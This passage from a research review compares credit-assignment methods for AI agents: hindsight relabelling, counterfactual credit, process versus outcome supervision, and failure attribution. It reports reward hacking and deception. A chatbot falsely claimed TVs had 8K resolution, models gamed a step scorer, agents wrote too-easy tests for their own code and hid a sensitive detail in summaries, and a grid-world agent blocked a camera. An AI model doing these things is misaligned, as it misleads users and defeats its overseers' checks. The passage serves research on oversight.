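In Ding's example, an agent has to find a supplier below a certain price, compares seven and finds one just above the limit. Relabelling the run as a good example of comparing suppliers is harmless, because the price limit is part of the goal and can change with it. But a ban on exposing customer data applies whatever the goal is, and Ding's definition of a valid new goal has no separate test for such rules.

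Kirtania and colleagues point out a similar reversal in the advice their system writes. After a failed run, the system may write that an approach doesn't work. If the same behavior passes under a new task, it recommends the approach. This reversal helps if the agent was competent but had the wrong task, and does harm if the behavior was unsafe under both tasks.

Whether evidence of the failure survives relabelling depends on what developers keep. Andrychowicz and colleagues store each step with both the original and the new goals and rewards, so the failure stays on record. Xu and colleagues also keep training on the original task. One of Ding's three output formats includes the run twice, with the new goal as the better example and with the old goal as the worse one. The other two formats include only the new goal. Developers can also store safety verdicts separately from goals, so that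 changing a goal doesn't erase the verdict.

### Imitating successful episodes

A simpler way to use results is to train an agent to imitate the successful episodes. A more general version, of which Decision Transformer is a well-known example, trains a model to predict the next action from the state and the final result. Users then give the model a high result as input, and it predicts the actions that go with that result.

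Training on relabelled episodes copies luck as well as skill. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with a small gambling problem. The recorded agent chooses each of three actions equally often. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half of the time but loses enough the other half to average −2.5. The third never pays exactly 1. Among the episodes that paid 1, two-thirds therefore contain the safe action and one-third contain the gamble. A model asked for a result of 1 copies those proportions and earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17 on average. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the proportions correctly.

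If the company keeps only successful migrations, the share of skipped checks among episodes with a stale backup falls from 50% to 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 25%. With a current backup, it stays at 50%. An agent that can see the backup's age and imitates these episodes succeeds 75% of the time when the backup is stale, up from 60%. Always checking would succeed 90% of the time.

Repeating the process with new episodes gradually removes the bad decisions. Each round divides the odds of skipping the check on a stale backup by three, so the agent skips it 10% of the time after the second round and 3.6% after the third. An agent that can't see the backup's age improves much more slowly. It still skips 47% of checks after one round and 20% after ten.

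Paster and colleagues prove that imitation can reliably deliver a requested result exactly when knowing that result doesn't improve predictions of how the environment will respond to the agent's actions. Success labels fail this condition. For example, skipping the check on a stale backup leads to success 30% of the time, but 100% of the time in a file of only successful episodes.

Their solution, ESPER, groups episodes in which the agent behaved similarly and replaces each episode's result with the average for its group. A lucky skipped check then has the same result as an unlucky one, 0.3, and a model asked for 0.9 will always check. ESPER trains one network to assign episodes to groups and a second to predict what the environment will do next. The first network learns to choose groups that describe the agent's actions but don't help the second predict. In the board game Connect Four, where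 the best possible average result is 1, Paster and colleagues scored 0.99 with ESPER and 0.80 with ordinary conditioning on results. In the puzzle game 2048, the scores were 0.81 and 0.57.

A file of successes is also poor evidence about safety, because every action in it was followed by success. An investigator who has only this file can't tell from the labels that skipping the check is dangerous. The only other clue is that the agent skips the check less often in the file than it usually does, which helps only if the investigator knows the usual rate.

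### Working back from the result to the action

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn this clue into a measure of credit. Let h(a | s, z) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that the episode ended with result z. They show that the action's advantage is

A(s, a) = average of [1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s, Z)] × Z,

where π is the agent's policy, Z is the result, and the average covers episodes in which the agent takes action a in state s. If the action makes a result more likely, h is higher than π and the bracket is positive. If the action makes no difference, h equals π and the bracket is zero.

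In the database example, failures have a result of 0 and drop out of the average. For a stale backup this leaves:

- skipping the check: 0.3 × (1 − 0.5/0.25) = −0.3
- making the check: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5/0.75) = +0.3

Both match the advantages from the original definition. When a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, Bayes' rule gives h = π × Q/V for a success, so π/h = V/Q. The formula becomes Q × (1 − V/Q) = Q − V, which is the advantage.

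The formula is valid only if every result the agent's policy can produce is still possible after the action. Suppose migrations from a stale backup always failed without a check. The result would be 0 each time, so the formula would give skipping the check an advantage of 0, although the true advantage would be 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also derive a version that assigns credit based on later states. If an action didn't change the chance of reaching a certain state, the reward received there doesn't count toward the action's credit. This reduces noise when an episode contains many rewards that the action didn't affect.

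### Judging an action against the same luck

Another way to remove luck is to compare the result with what one would have expected given how lucky the agent was. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who plays soccer badly but wins because her teammate Megan turns out to be very strong. Before the game, Alice could expect to win half of the time, so a standard method would credit her actions for the unexpected win. If the comparison takes Megan's strength into account, the win is expected and Alice's actions get almost no credit.

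Suppose the database agent can't see the backup's age when it decides whether to check, but the company learns the age later. The company can then compare the outcome of a migration from a stale backup with the 60% success rate for stale backups instead of the overall rate of 88%. This reduces the variance of the credit by about 19% without changing the average effect of checking.

The later information must not depend on the agent's action. Suppose the company also accounted for whether the agent had made a fresh copy of the backup, which happens only after a check. It would then compare episodes with a check to a 90% success rate and episodes without one to a 30% rate. Both decisions would get an average credit of zero, and the damage from skipping the check would look like bad luck. Mesnard and colleagues prevent this by training a network to extract information that helps predict the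 result but does not depend on the agent's action.

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, ask what would have happened in a specific episode if the agent had acted differently. They rerun the episode in simulation and replace some of its actions with choices from a baseline policy, such as the agent's own. They reuse the recorded chance events where the new run matches the recorded one and sample new events where it differs.

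An action's effect can depend on which other actions are replaced. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among players, accounts for this. In principle, the method replaces the actions one at a time, in every possible order. An action's credit is the average drop in the result, across these orders, when that action is replaced. The credits add up to the recorded result minus the expected result with every action replaced.

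If the backup is stale and the agent skips the check but the migration succeeds, the result is 1. The credit for skipping is that result minus the average result under a baseline policy. If the baseline is the agent's own policy, it skips the check again half of the time, which reproduces the success, and checks the other half, which succeeds 90% of the time. The credit is then 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = +0.05. If the migration fails, the result is 0 and skipping again reproduces the failure, so the credit is 0 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9) = −0.45.

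| Method | Credit for skipping if the migration succeeds | Credit for skipping if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result minus the group's average | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Return-conditioned formula | −1 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Counterfactual Shapley value | +0.05 | −0.45 | −0.3 |

All three methods give the same average for how bad the decision is, which is what matters for training. But they give different values for every episode, so an investigator can't treat any of these numbers as the true measure of blame for a particular run. The return-conditioned figures also depend on how the company scores results. If a success counted as 0 and a failure as −1, skipping the check would get 0 in a lucky success and −0.43 in a failure, with the same average of −0.3.

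The Shapley values depend on an assumption about whether migrations that succeed without a check would also have succeeded with one. If all of them would have, a skipped check should get 0 instead of +0.05 when the migration succeeds, and −0.43 when it fails. The agent either checks or skips the check in any one migration, so no number of outcome labels could show which assumption is right.

Li and colleagues tested whether their method could separate skill from luck in a simulated task with 100 steps. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip determines the reward, and nothing the agent does afterwards matters. A correct method should give the last action no credit on the luck branch, and give the first action more credit when it leads to the skill branch and a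 success. Of the methods they compared, only theirs did both.

This didn't always lead to faster learning. Without added noise in the rewards, several older methods learned the task as well or better. When the researchers added noise with a standard deviation three times the size of the reward, their method did best, because most of the noise was the same in the recorded and simulated runs and canceled out. The method also needs an environment it can rerun from altered states, which is easy in a small simulation but difficult with a company's live systems.

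The credit also depends on the baseline. In a task where an agent had to fetch a key and open a door, a baseline of random behavior spread the credit almost evenly over the steps. Using a policy that could already find its way as the baseline moved the credit away from the steps after the door. When the agent skips the check on a stale backup, a baseline that always checks doubles both the average blame and the size of the advantage. The average blame is still zero when the backup is current.

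### Showing evaluators the consequences

Hindsight can also reveal harm. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people often rate an AI system's answer before they know how it will turn out, so they have to predict whether the advice is going to work. The system can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a system for making people too optimistic.

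In one study, chatbots were trained to advise shoppers, with a language model playing the shoppers and judging the advice. When feedback came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to shoppers fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the required 8K resolution when neither did. The alternative method simulated the purchase and its consequences before asking for a rating. A chatbot trained this way said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

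The researchers then tested the chatbots with 200 human participants. They measured benefit as −1 for a product that didn't meet the shopper's requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product:

| Measure | Training with immediate feedback | Training with hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
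| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally at first, and their ratings diverged only after they learned whether the product met their needs. The outcome gave them evidence that was not apparent from the conversation. Relabelling a failed run can hide this kind of evidence.

An imperfect simulation can still remove the incentive to mislead. Liang and colleagues keep the chatbot's answer out of the model that predicts how good the products are, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by exaggerating. However, their simulated purchases are simple, and they acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes may need a more elaborate simulation.

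Luck can still mislead an evaluator who sees only one outcome. Blier and Ollivier compare the error in relabelling to hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened. Someone who learns that a migration succeeded may decide skipping the check was reasonable. If they saw ten simulated migrations from the same stale backup, they would see about seven fail.

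Simulated consequences can also include harm that didn't happen in the recorded episode. If the agent briefly leaves customer records in a public folder, a simulation that includes other people on the internet would sometimes show a stranger downloading them. The evaluator could then mark the episode down even if nobody actually downloaded them.

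## What does feedback on each step add?

Process labels are attractive mainly because they can mark a step as wrong even if the result was right. For example, anyone who reads the record of a migration can see that the agent skipped the backup check, whatever happened afterwards. Most of the evidence about how well these labels work comes from mathematics, where researchers can check both the answer and the reasoning.

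### The mathematics experiments

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback by training a 70-billion-parameter language model in two ways on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One version learned to imitate, line by line, complete solutions written by people. The other started from five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Both versions answered each test problem by majority vote over 96 attempts.

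The two models' final answers were about equally good, with 22.3% wrong for the imitating model and 23.5% for the outcome-trained model. Human raters then checked the reasoning behind 200 right answers from each model, and found mistakes in 11.4% of the imitating model's solutions and 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's. So the outcome-trained model reached a right answer through faulty reasoning on about 15% of all problems, and the imitating model on about 9%. In one such solution, the outcome-trained model calculated the right number of face masks after writing "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day".

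The exact percentages are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The figures were 4.8% and 7.9% for mistakes that both raters saw, and 18.0% and 31.7% for mistakes that at least one rater saw.

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models, which score solutions so that a program can pick the best of several attempts. One was trained on 9,856 human labels on single steps, and the other only on whether the final answers were right. Using these models to pick from the imitating model's attempts cut the share of right answers with faulty reasoning from 11.4% to 3.5% with step labels and to 4.4% with outcome labels.

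The second result is surprising because the outcome-trained scorer had never seen a step label, yet its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that the scorer found it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in fields other than mathematics, where bad steps can lead to good results more often.

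*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model (GPT-4) and far more labels. People marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first mistake, producing about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model trained on these labels then chose among many attempts by a fixed solver, and its choices were right on 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority vote.

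The two scorers had learned from different solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They trained small scorers on identical solutions and varied only the type of label. The scorers trained on step labels did better with every amount of data. They think the earlier study found little difference in final answers because it used so few step labels.

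One proposed explanation is that step labels make credit assignment easier. On a hard problem, most attempts contain a mistake somewhere, so learning that another one failed adds little. Step labels also show where the first mistake occurred and that every earlier step was correct. This fits theoretical results showing that, on tasks where every step has to be right, one episode with step labels can replace millions of outcome labels.

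However, Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers. Their results show that step labels help a scorer find right answers, but they don't show how often the reasoning behind those answers was sound. OpenAI also cautioned in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* that nobody knew how far the findings would extend beyond mathematics.

### A valid step and a promising step

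In both of these studies, people judged whether a step was valid. That is slow work, and later researchers looked for a way to label steps automatically. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, defined a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. They had a model continue the solution N times from each step and computed one of two labels:

- **hard label:** 1 if at least one of the N continuations reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise
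- **soft label:** the share of the N continuations that reach the right answer

Wang, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral-7B, with rewards after every step from a scorer trained on the hard labels. The model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on school problems and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems. Using a scorer trained on outcomes raised it less, to 81.8% and 31.3%.

People often call both approaches process supervision, but they measure different things. A judge compares a step with a rule or a standard of reasoning. The automatic method runs the task to the end several times and counts the successes, so its step labels consist entirely of outcome labels. The database agent shows the difference. Here the hard label uses four continuations:

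| Backup | Check | Soft label | Probability that the hard label is 1 | Verdict of a judge who knows the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | made | 0.95 | over 99.9% | valid |
| Current | skipped | 0.95 | over 99.9% | invalid |
| Stale | made | 0.9 | over 99.9% | valid |
| Stale | skipped | 0.3 | 76% | invalid |

If the backup is current, continuations don't reveal whether the agent obeyed the rule. They also don't reveal whether it briefly copied customer records to a public folder, but a judge can detect that by reading only the copy command.

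The hard label is often wrong even about a step that does matter. Skipping the check on a stale backup still leads to success 30% of the time, so the probability of at least one success is 76% with four continuations (1 − 0.7⁴) and 94% with eight. Running more continuations therefore makes the hard label less accurate. Wang, Li and colleagues saw something similar when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, apparently because more bad steps passed. The soft label doesn't have this problem, because it settles at 0.3 as continuations are added.

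Automatic labels also depend on the model that writes the continuations. A sound step gets a low score if the model is too weak to finish the task from there. Wang, Li and colleagues got better labels from larger models, and from models already trained on the same problems.

### Why an advantage can serve as a reward

A soft label mixes the quality of a step with the difficulty of the situation. Any step the agent takes with a current backup will score about 0.95, however pointless it is. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, avoid this by scoring the change. They run nine continuations from the point before a step and nine from the point after it, and credit the step with the difference in average results:

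Â(s, a) = V̂(s′) − V̂(s)

This is an estimate of the step's advantage. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely.

The identity from the first section shows why this improves the final result. Suppose a new policy runs the episodes, while the values, advantages and luck terms still refer to the old policy. The sum telescopes whoever chose the actions, so the identity still holds. The luck terms average zero over many episodes, which leaves

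average result of the new policy = average starting value under the old policy + average total of the old policy's advantages.

A policy that collects more of the old policy's advantages therefore improves on the old policy's results by exactly that amount. For example, the database agent succeeds in 88% of its episodes. If it always checked, it would collect an advantage of +0.3 in the 20% of episodes with a stale backup and zero in the rest. Its success rate would be 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.94, which matches the 6% failure rate calculated earlier for this policy. The developer then has to estimate the advantages again for the new policy.

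Kazemnejad and colleagues compared their method with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common training method that uses a separate network to predict values. When they used this network to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training. Using continuations to pick the step was far more reliable. Generating continuations takes time, but the new method still matched PPO's best accuracy on competition problems in one-third to two-thirds of the time PPO took. They also found that most steps in a solution had almost no effect on the chance of success.

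Nine continuations from each point are enough for training, where errors average out over many steps, but not for blaming a particular step. When the agent skips the check on a stale backup, its true chance of success falls from 0.6 to 0.3. With nine continuations from each point, the estimate of that drop has a standard error of 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 180 continuations from each point.

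Agents that use tools also raise two problems that don't arise in written mathematics. First, the change in average results includes luck, as RUDDER's shares do, unless the step fully determines the next state, as adding a line of text does. Second, running continuations requires returning to an earlier state, which may be impossible once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file.

### Doubts about step scorers

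DeepSeek decided against using process reward models, which score each step, when it trained its R1 reasoning model (2025). Its researchers found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning. They also found it hard to decide whether a step was correct, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labeling didn't scale. They expected a model trained against a learned scorer to exploit the scorer's mistakes. They considered such scorers useful for ranking finished answers, but not worth the extra computing power in large-scale training.

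In its 2025 paper on training these scorers, Alibaba's Qwen team found that labels from continuations worked worse than labels from human or AI judges. A model can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, so a successful continuation doesn't prove that the step was correct. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a gap on ProcessBench, a test in which a scorer has to find the first mistake in a solution or recognize that there is none. A 7-billion-parameter scorer trained on labels from continuations got 28.9 out of 100, and one trained on the human labels from Lightman and colleagues got 56.5. The gap was small on school problems (62.5 and 68.2) but large on the hardest set (7.7 and 44.3).

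Models can also learn to exploit step scores. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained models to maximize the product of a scorer's step scores instead of the number of right answers. The scores rose quickly while the share of right answers stayed almost flat, because the models learned to write long, orderly solutions that the scorer rated highly despite basic errors. On school problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way got 31% right, compared with 71% for one trained on outcomes. A 7-billion-parameter model lost almost no accuracy.

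The problem became clear when the models were graded by a second scorer that had not been used in training. The exploiting model averaged 0.51 on the scorer it had trained against and 0.03 on the second. The model trained with Agrawal and colleagues' own method averaged 0.20 and 0.14. Both models answered correctly less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so the outcome labels would not have shown which one reasoned better. The training scorer would not have shown it either, because it rated the exploiting model higher.

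Their method, VeriGate, uses step scores only when outcomes provide no training signal. Group Relative Policy Optimization compares several attempts at the same problem, so outcomes provide no signal if every attempt fails. At the start of training, every attempt failed on 46% of the competition problems. If some attempts succeed and others fail, VeriGate uses the outcomes alone. If all of them fail, it credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later scores, compared with the average for the group. This raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of competition problems from 15% to 28%, although the gains on most other sets were small.

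VeriGate's rule makes sense if only the right answer matters, but it would not help with the database agent's rule violations. Once one migration in the group succeeds, the method no longer uses the step scores, so an agent that skipped the check and succeeded would get full credit. A company that cares about violations needs to examine the successful episodes too.

### Step scores from a model's own training

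Another way to score an agent's steps without continuations is to compare the trained model with an earlier version of itself. Developers often train a model to get good results while penalizing it for moving too far from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, use the fact that the best policy under such a penalty has a simple form:

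π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β]

Here π_ref is the reference model's policy, π* is the best policy after training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The values Q and V include the cost of future penalties. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the advantage:

Q(s, a) − V(s) = β × log[π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)]

An action therefore has a positive score if training made it more likely. Oh and colleagues call this score the progress advantage. Earlier work used the same ratio to recover the reward for each step, but only in deterministic environments. The formula for the advantage also holds when chance affects what happens next, because Q averages over what might follow.

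Suppose the reference version of the database agent can see the backup's age and checks half the time, and β is 0.2. With a stale backup, training would make the agent check 95% of the time. Using unrounded probabilities, the scores would be 0.2 × log(0.95/0.5) = +0.13 for checking and 0.2 × log(0.05/0.5) = −0.47 for skipping. They differ by 0.6, as the success rates do, but they don't average zero like ordinary advantages because they include the penalty. With a current backup, training on outcomes alone would leave the agent checking half the time, and both choices would score zero. The method can recover only what the training rewarded, so the scores would reflect rule-following if the developer had rewarded that too.

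Oh and colleagues tested the score on agents that shop online, use software tools and serve customers. When they used it to choose the best of eight attempts, the average success rate was 38.8% for one model and 62.1% for another, compared with 33.1% and 54.7% for a random choice. They also used it to predict whether four agents would succeed at customer service. Its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.87 on airline tasks and from 0.66 to 0.72 on retail tasks, where a large commercial model acting as a judge did much better for three of the four agents.

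The theory assumes that training has found the best possible policy and that the right reference model is available. Developers rarely publish intermediate versions of their models, so Oh and colleagues usually had to use a substitute reference. To measure how much the substitution mattered, they trained a small model on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When they used the true reference, choosing by score gave them a successful attempt for every puzzle, but with a substitute it was only 4.1 percentage points better than choosing at random.

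### When outcome training teaches a model to check steps

The outcome-trained scorer in the 2022 experiments learned to recognize sound steps. Fan and colleagues turn this side effect into a method and explain when it should work. Their model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, so nobody grades its marks on the steps. But if checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, training will favor reasoning that checks them well.

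Training with 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised one 4-billion-parameter model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus scored about 79 without special training. The gain didn't come from a general improvement in mathematics. Training a closely related model to solve problems left its score at about 63, while training it with outcome-labelled solutions instead raised the score to 77.7.

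They also prove a lower bound on how much the model's written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. The terms on the right are:

- H(D | R), the uncertainty about the outcome D given only R, the model's impression of the solution before it starts to reason
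- H_b(Pₑ), the uncertainty of an event with probability Pₑ, where Pₑ is how often the model predicts the outcome wrongly
- H(D | Y, R), the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if the model also knew the correct label Y for every step

Suppose that 12% of solutions fail, the model's first impression contains no clue about which ones, and its reasoning always leads to the right prediction. The first term is then 0.53 bits and the second is zero. In a strict proof, the step labels determine whether the proof is correct, so the third term is also zero. The reasoning must therefore contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

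The database agent fails just as often, but its outcome depends much less on its steps. Its migrations fail 6% of the time after the required check and 18% of the time without it. A label recording whether the agent made the check reduces uncertainty about the outcome only from 0.53 to 0.50 bits, so the bound is about 0.03 bits, although the label itself contains a full bit. A model could predict every outcome and still reveal almost nothing about whether the agent followed the rule. If all the backups were current, the bound would be zero. A model might detect a skipped check anyway, but training on outcome labels would not reward it for doing so.

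Fan and colleagues list four conditions that weaken the effect, and their experiments offer some evidence for each:

- **The model can guess the outcome without checking the steps.** One older model quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its score for finding mistakes peaked early and then fell. It had apparently learned to tell that a solution was wrong without locating the error.
- **Training fails to improve the predictions.** When the researchers had a model give its labels without reasoning first, its outcome predictions got worse and its ability to find mistakes barely changed.
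- **The steps only loosely determine the outcome.** On tasks for tool-using agents, the method raised the share of episodes in which a model correctly located the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, to between 45% and 49%. The researchers point out that agents often fail because they left something out or searched in the wrong place, without taking any clearly invalid step.
- **The model is too weak to reason step by step.** Models that already wrote long, careful reasoning generally gained more.

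Even in mathematics, the step labels are imperfect. Two experts checked 60 solutions and found that one of the trained models had correctly located the first mistake in 78% of them and correctly explained it in 63%.

### The safety case for judging steps

The difference between the two kinds of feedback is probably smaller in mathematics than in some other tasks, because a wrong step there usually makes a wrong answer more likely. Uesato and colleagues expect a larger difference where bad behavior can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings. In the 2022 essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes", Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a nonprofit research group, argued more generally that developers should build AI systems from steps that people can understand and check, because a system trained only on results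 may learn to game whatever measures those results.

Uesato and colleagues apply this argument to tampering, in which an agent interferes with the feedback it receives. Suppose an assistant can steer its users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Training will encourage this if the reward is the users' later satisfaction. If people instead rate each action on its merits, the later change in their preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. The assistant may still influence its users, but training no longer encourages it to. A developer could also try to detect and punish tampering, but this works only for the kinds someone notices.

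This protection depends on which kind of process supervision the developer uses. Scores based on continuations credit an early step with everything that follows from it, including successful tampering. In the database example, an agent might write its own test for the new database early in the migration and make it so weak that any result passes. The test would get a high score because continuations from that point would nearly always succeed, although a judge who read it would probably reject it.

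Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a training method on this idea called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step and from an overseer's opinion of how useful the step is likely to be, but gets no credit for the step's later results. The overseer can plan ahead, but the agent has no incentive to use one step to set up a trick that increases its reward in a later one.

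They tested MONA in three settings where agents learned such tricks under ordinary reinforcement learning. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on passing its own tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. In another, a model had to summarize loan applications without revealing a sensitive detail about the applicant, then use the summary to make a decision. The reward favored biased decisions, and the model learned to secretly encode the detail in the summary. In the third, a simple grid world, an agent was supposed to put one box in a hole but learned to block a security camera so that it could put in more. Agents trained with MONA did not learn these tricks.

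MONA protects only against schemes that need several steps, so the agent can still learn to fool the overseer in a single step. The agent may also miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize. Uesato and colleagues mention computer chip design, where a program can optimize a layout for power use and area without anyone understanding each move. Judging each move would require a chip designer, perhaps one more skilled than any alive today.

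Judges also make mistakes on steps they understand. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of their human labels because the annotators disagreed too much or the problem was ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues hired only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 75% of test questions. These were mathematics problems with a known answer, and an agent's commands may be harder to judge. Small error rates also add up over long episodes. A judge who wrongly flags 1% of sound steps would flag at least one step in 47% of flawless 64-step episodes.

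Feedback on each step also costs more. In the 2022 experiments, a final answer was one to four tokens long, while a full solution took hundreds. An AI judge is cheaper than a person, but training an agent against it brings back the risk that the agent will learn to exploit the judge. Penalizing a model's written reasoning can also teach it to leave out what it is doing. A company can avoid some of this risk by using process labels to monitor or investigate its agents without training on those labels.

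Finally, a judge who looks only at the steps an agent took can miss the ones it should have taken. When the database agent skips the check, the record contains no "skip" command to mark as invalid. The judge has to know that the rule exists, remember that no check was run, and mark the first command that touches the data, even though that command might look ordinary on its own.

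## Can the deciding error be found in a failed run of a language-model agent?

Reading every step of every episode takes a lot of work, so developers often look closely only at the episodes that failed. Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step that caused a failure. Researchers often study teams of language-model agents that take turns, such as a planner, a web browser and a programmer, so they usually also want to know which agent was responsible.

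### The test for a decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the decisive error with a counterfactual test. They take a failed episode, imagine a correct action at step t, keep everything before it and let the later steps adjust. If the episode would then have succeeded, the error at step t is decisive:

Δₜ = 1 if the episode failed but would have succeeded with step t corrected, and 0 otherwise.

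If several steps pass the test, they choose the earliest.

The answer depends on what we assume about the steps after the corrected one. If we assume they are all correct, fixing almost any early slip leads to success, even a slip that had nothing to do with the failure. If we assume they only respond to the change, a second, independent mistake may still ruin the run, in which case no single correction is enough. In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) allow for this by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough, although in practice they concentrate on cases with one step.

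Chance also complicates the search for a decisive error. Suppose the database agent skips the check on a stale backup and the migration fails. With a stale backup, 70% of migrations fail without a check and 10% fail with one. A check would therefore have prevented between 86% and 100% of the failures that occurred without one, depending on how many of those migrations would have failed either way. As with the Shapley values, outcome labels can't determine the exact figure. With a current backup, 5% of migrations fail whether or not the agent checks. If the agent made no other mistake, such a failure is due to bad luck and has no decisive error.

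*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the deciding error as the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, which resembles the dead ends in the sepsis study. Suppose the agent skips the check at step 2, then at step 30 ignores a record count that shows missing orders, although the old server could still supply them. Zhang and colleagues' rule would select step 2, because a check there would have saved the migration. Chen and colleagues' definition would select step 30, because that was the last chance to recover. Similarly, if one agent invents a fact and the agent assigned to verify it lets it through, Chen and colleagues blame the verifier.

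### How often people agree

People label these benchmarks by reading the records, and they often disagree. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later re-examined 29 of these runs and considered the label uncertain in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the fault. For example, a planner told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step.

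Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that, for many failures, there is no single right answer about which step was to blame. They asked three experts to independently mark every step they thought had led to the failure in each of 289 runs. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by only one expert. The experts had different ideas of a sound approach, so one might object to an agent that started by writing code while another thought this was fine.

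This measure is demanding because each expert could mark any number of steps. When annotators had to choose one step per run, Chen and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.64 before discussion, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the responsible agent was 0.72. Labels from language models also differ. For *ReCast* (2026), three models labelled 1,496 failed runs. All three labels matched on 766 runs, and people had to settle 384.

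Accuracy in these tests measures how often a method agrees with a label, and that label may be doubtful. When Ma and colleagues asked GPT-5 to find the decisive error, it chose the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

### Asking a model to find the step

The 184 runs form a benchmark called Who&When. Each is a failed attempt at a practical question that requires work such as searching websites or reading files. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team, and average 52 steps. Researchers have since tested many methods on the benchmark, including the progress advantage of Oh and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues started with three ways of prompting a language model:

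- **All-at-once:** the model reads the whole record and names the agent and the step.
- **Step-by-step:** the model reads the record one step at a time and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Binary search:** the model decides which half of the record contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

When GPT-4o wasn't given the right answer to the original question, it found the labelled step in 14% to 17% of the short runs, depending on the method, and in 4% to 9% of the long ones. Random guesses would have scored 19% and 4%. Reading the whole run at once worked best for naming the agent, at just over 50% accuracy. Step-by-step reading was usually better for finding the step, but it used about five times as many tokens on the long runs. In runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the labelled step.

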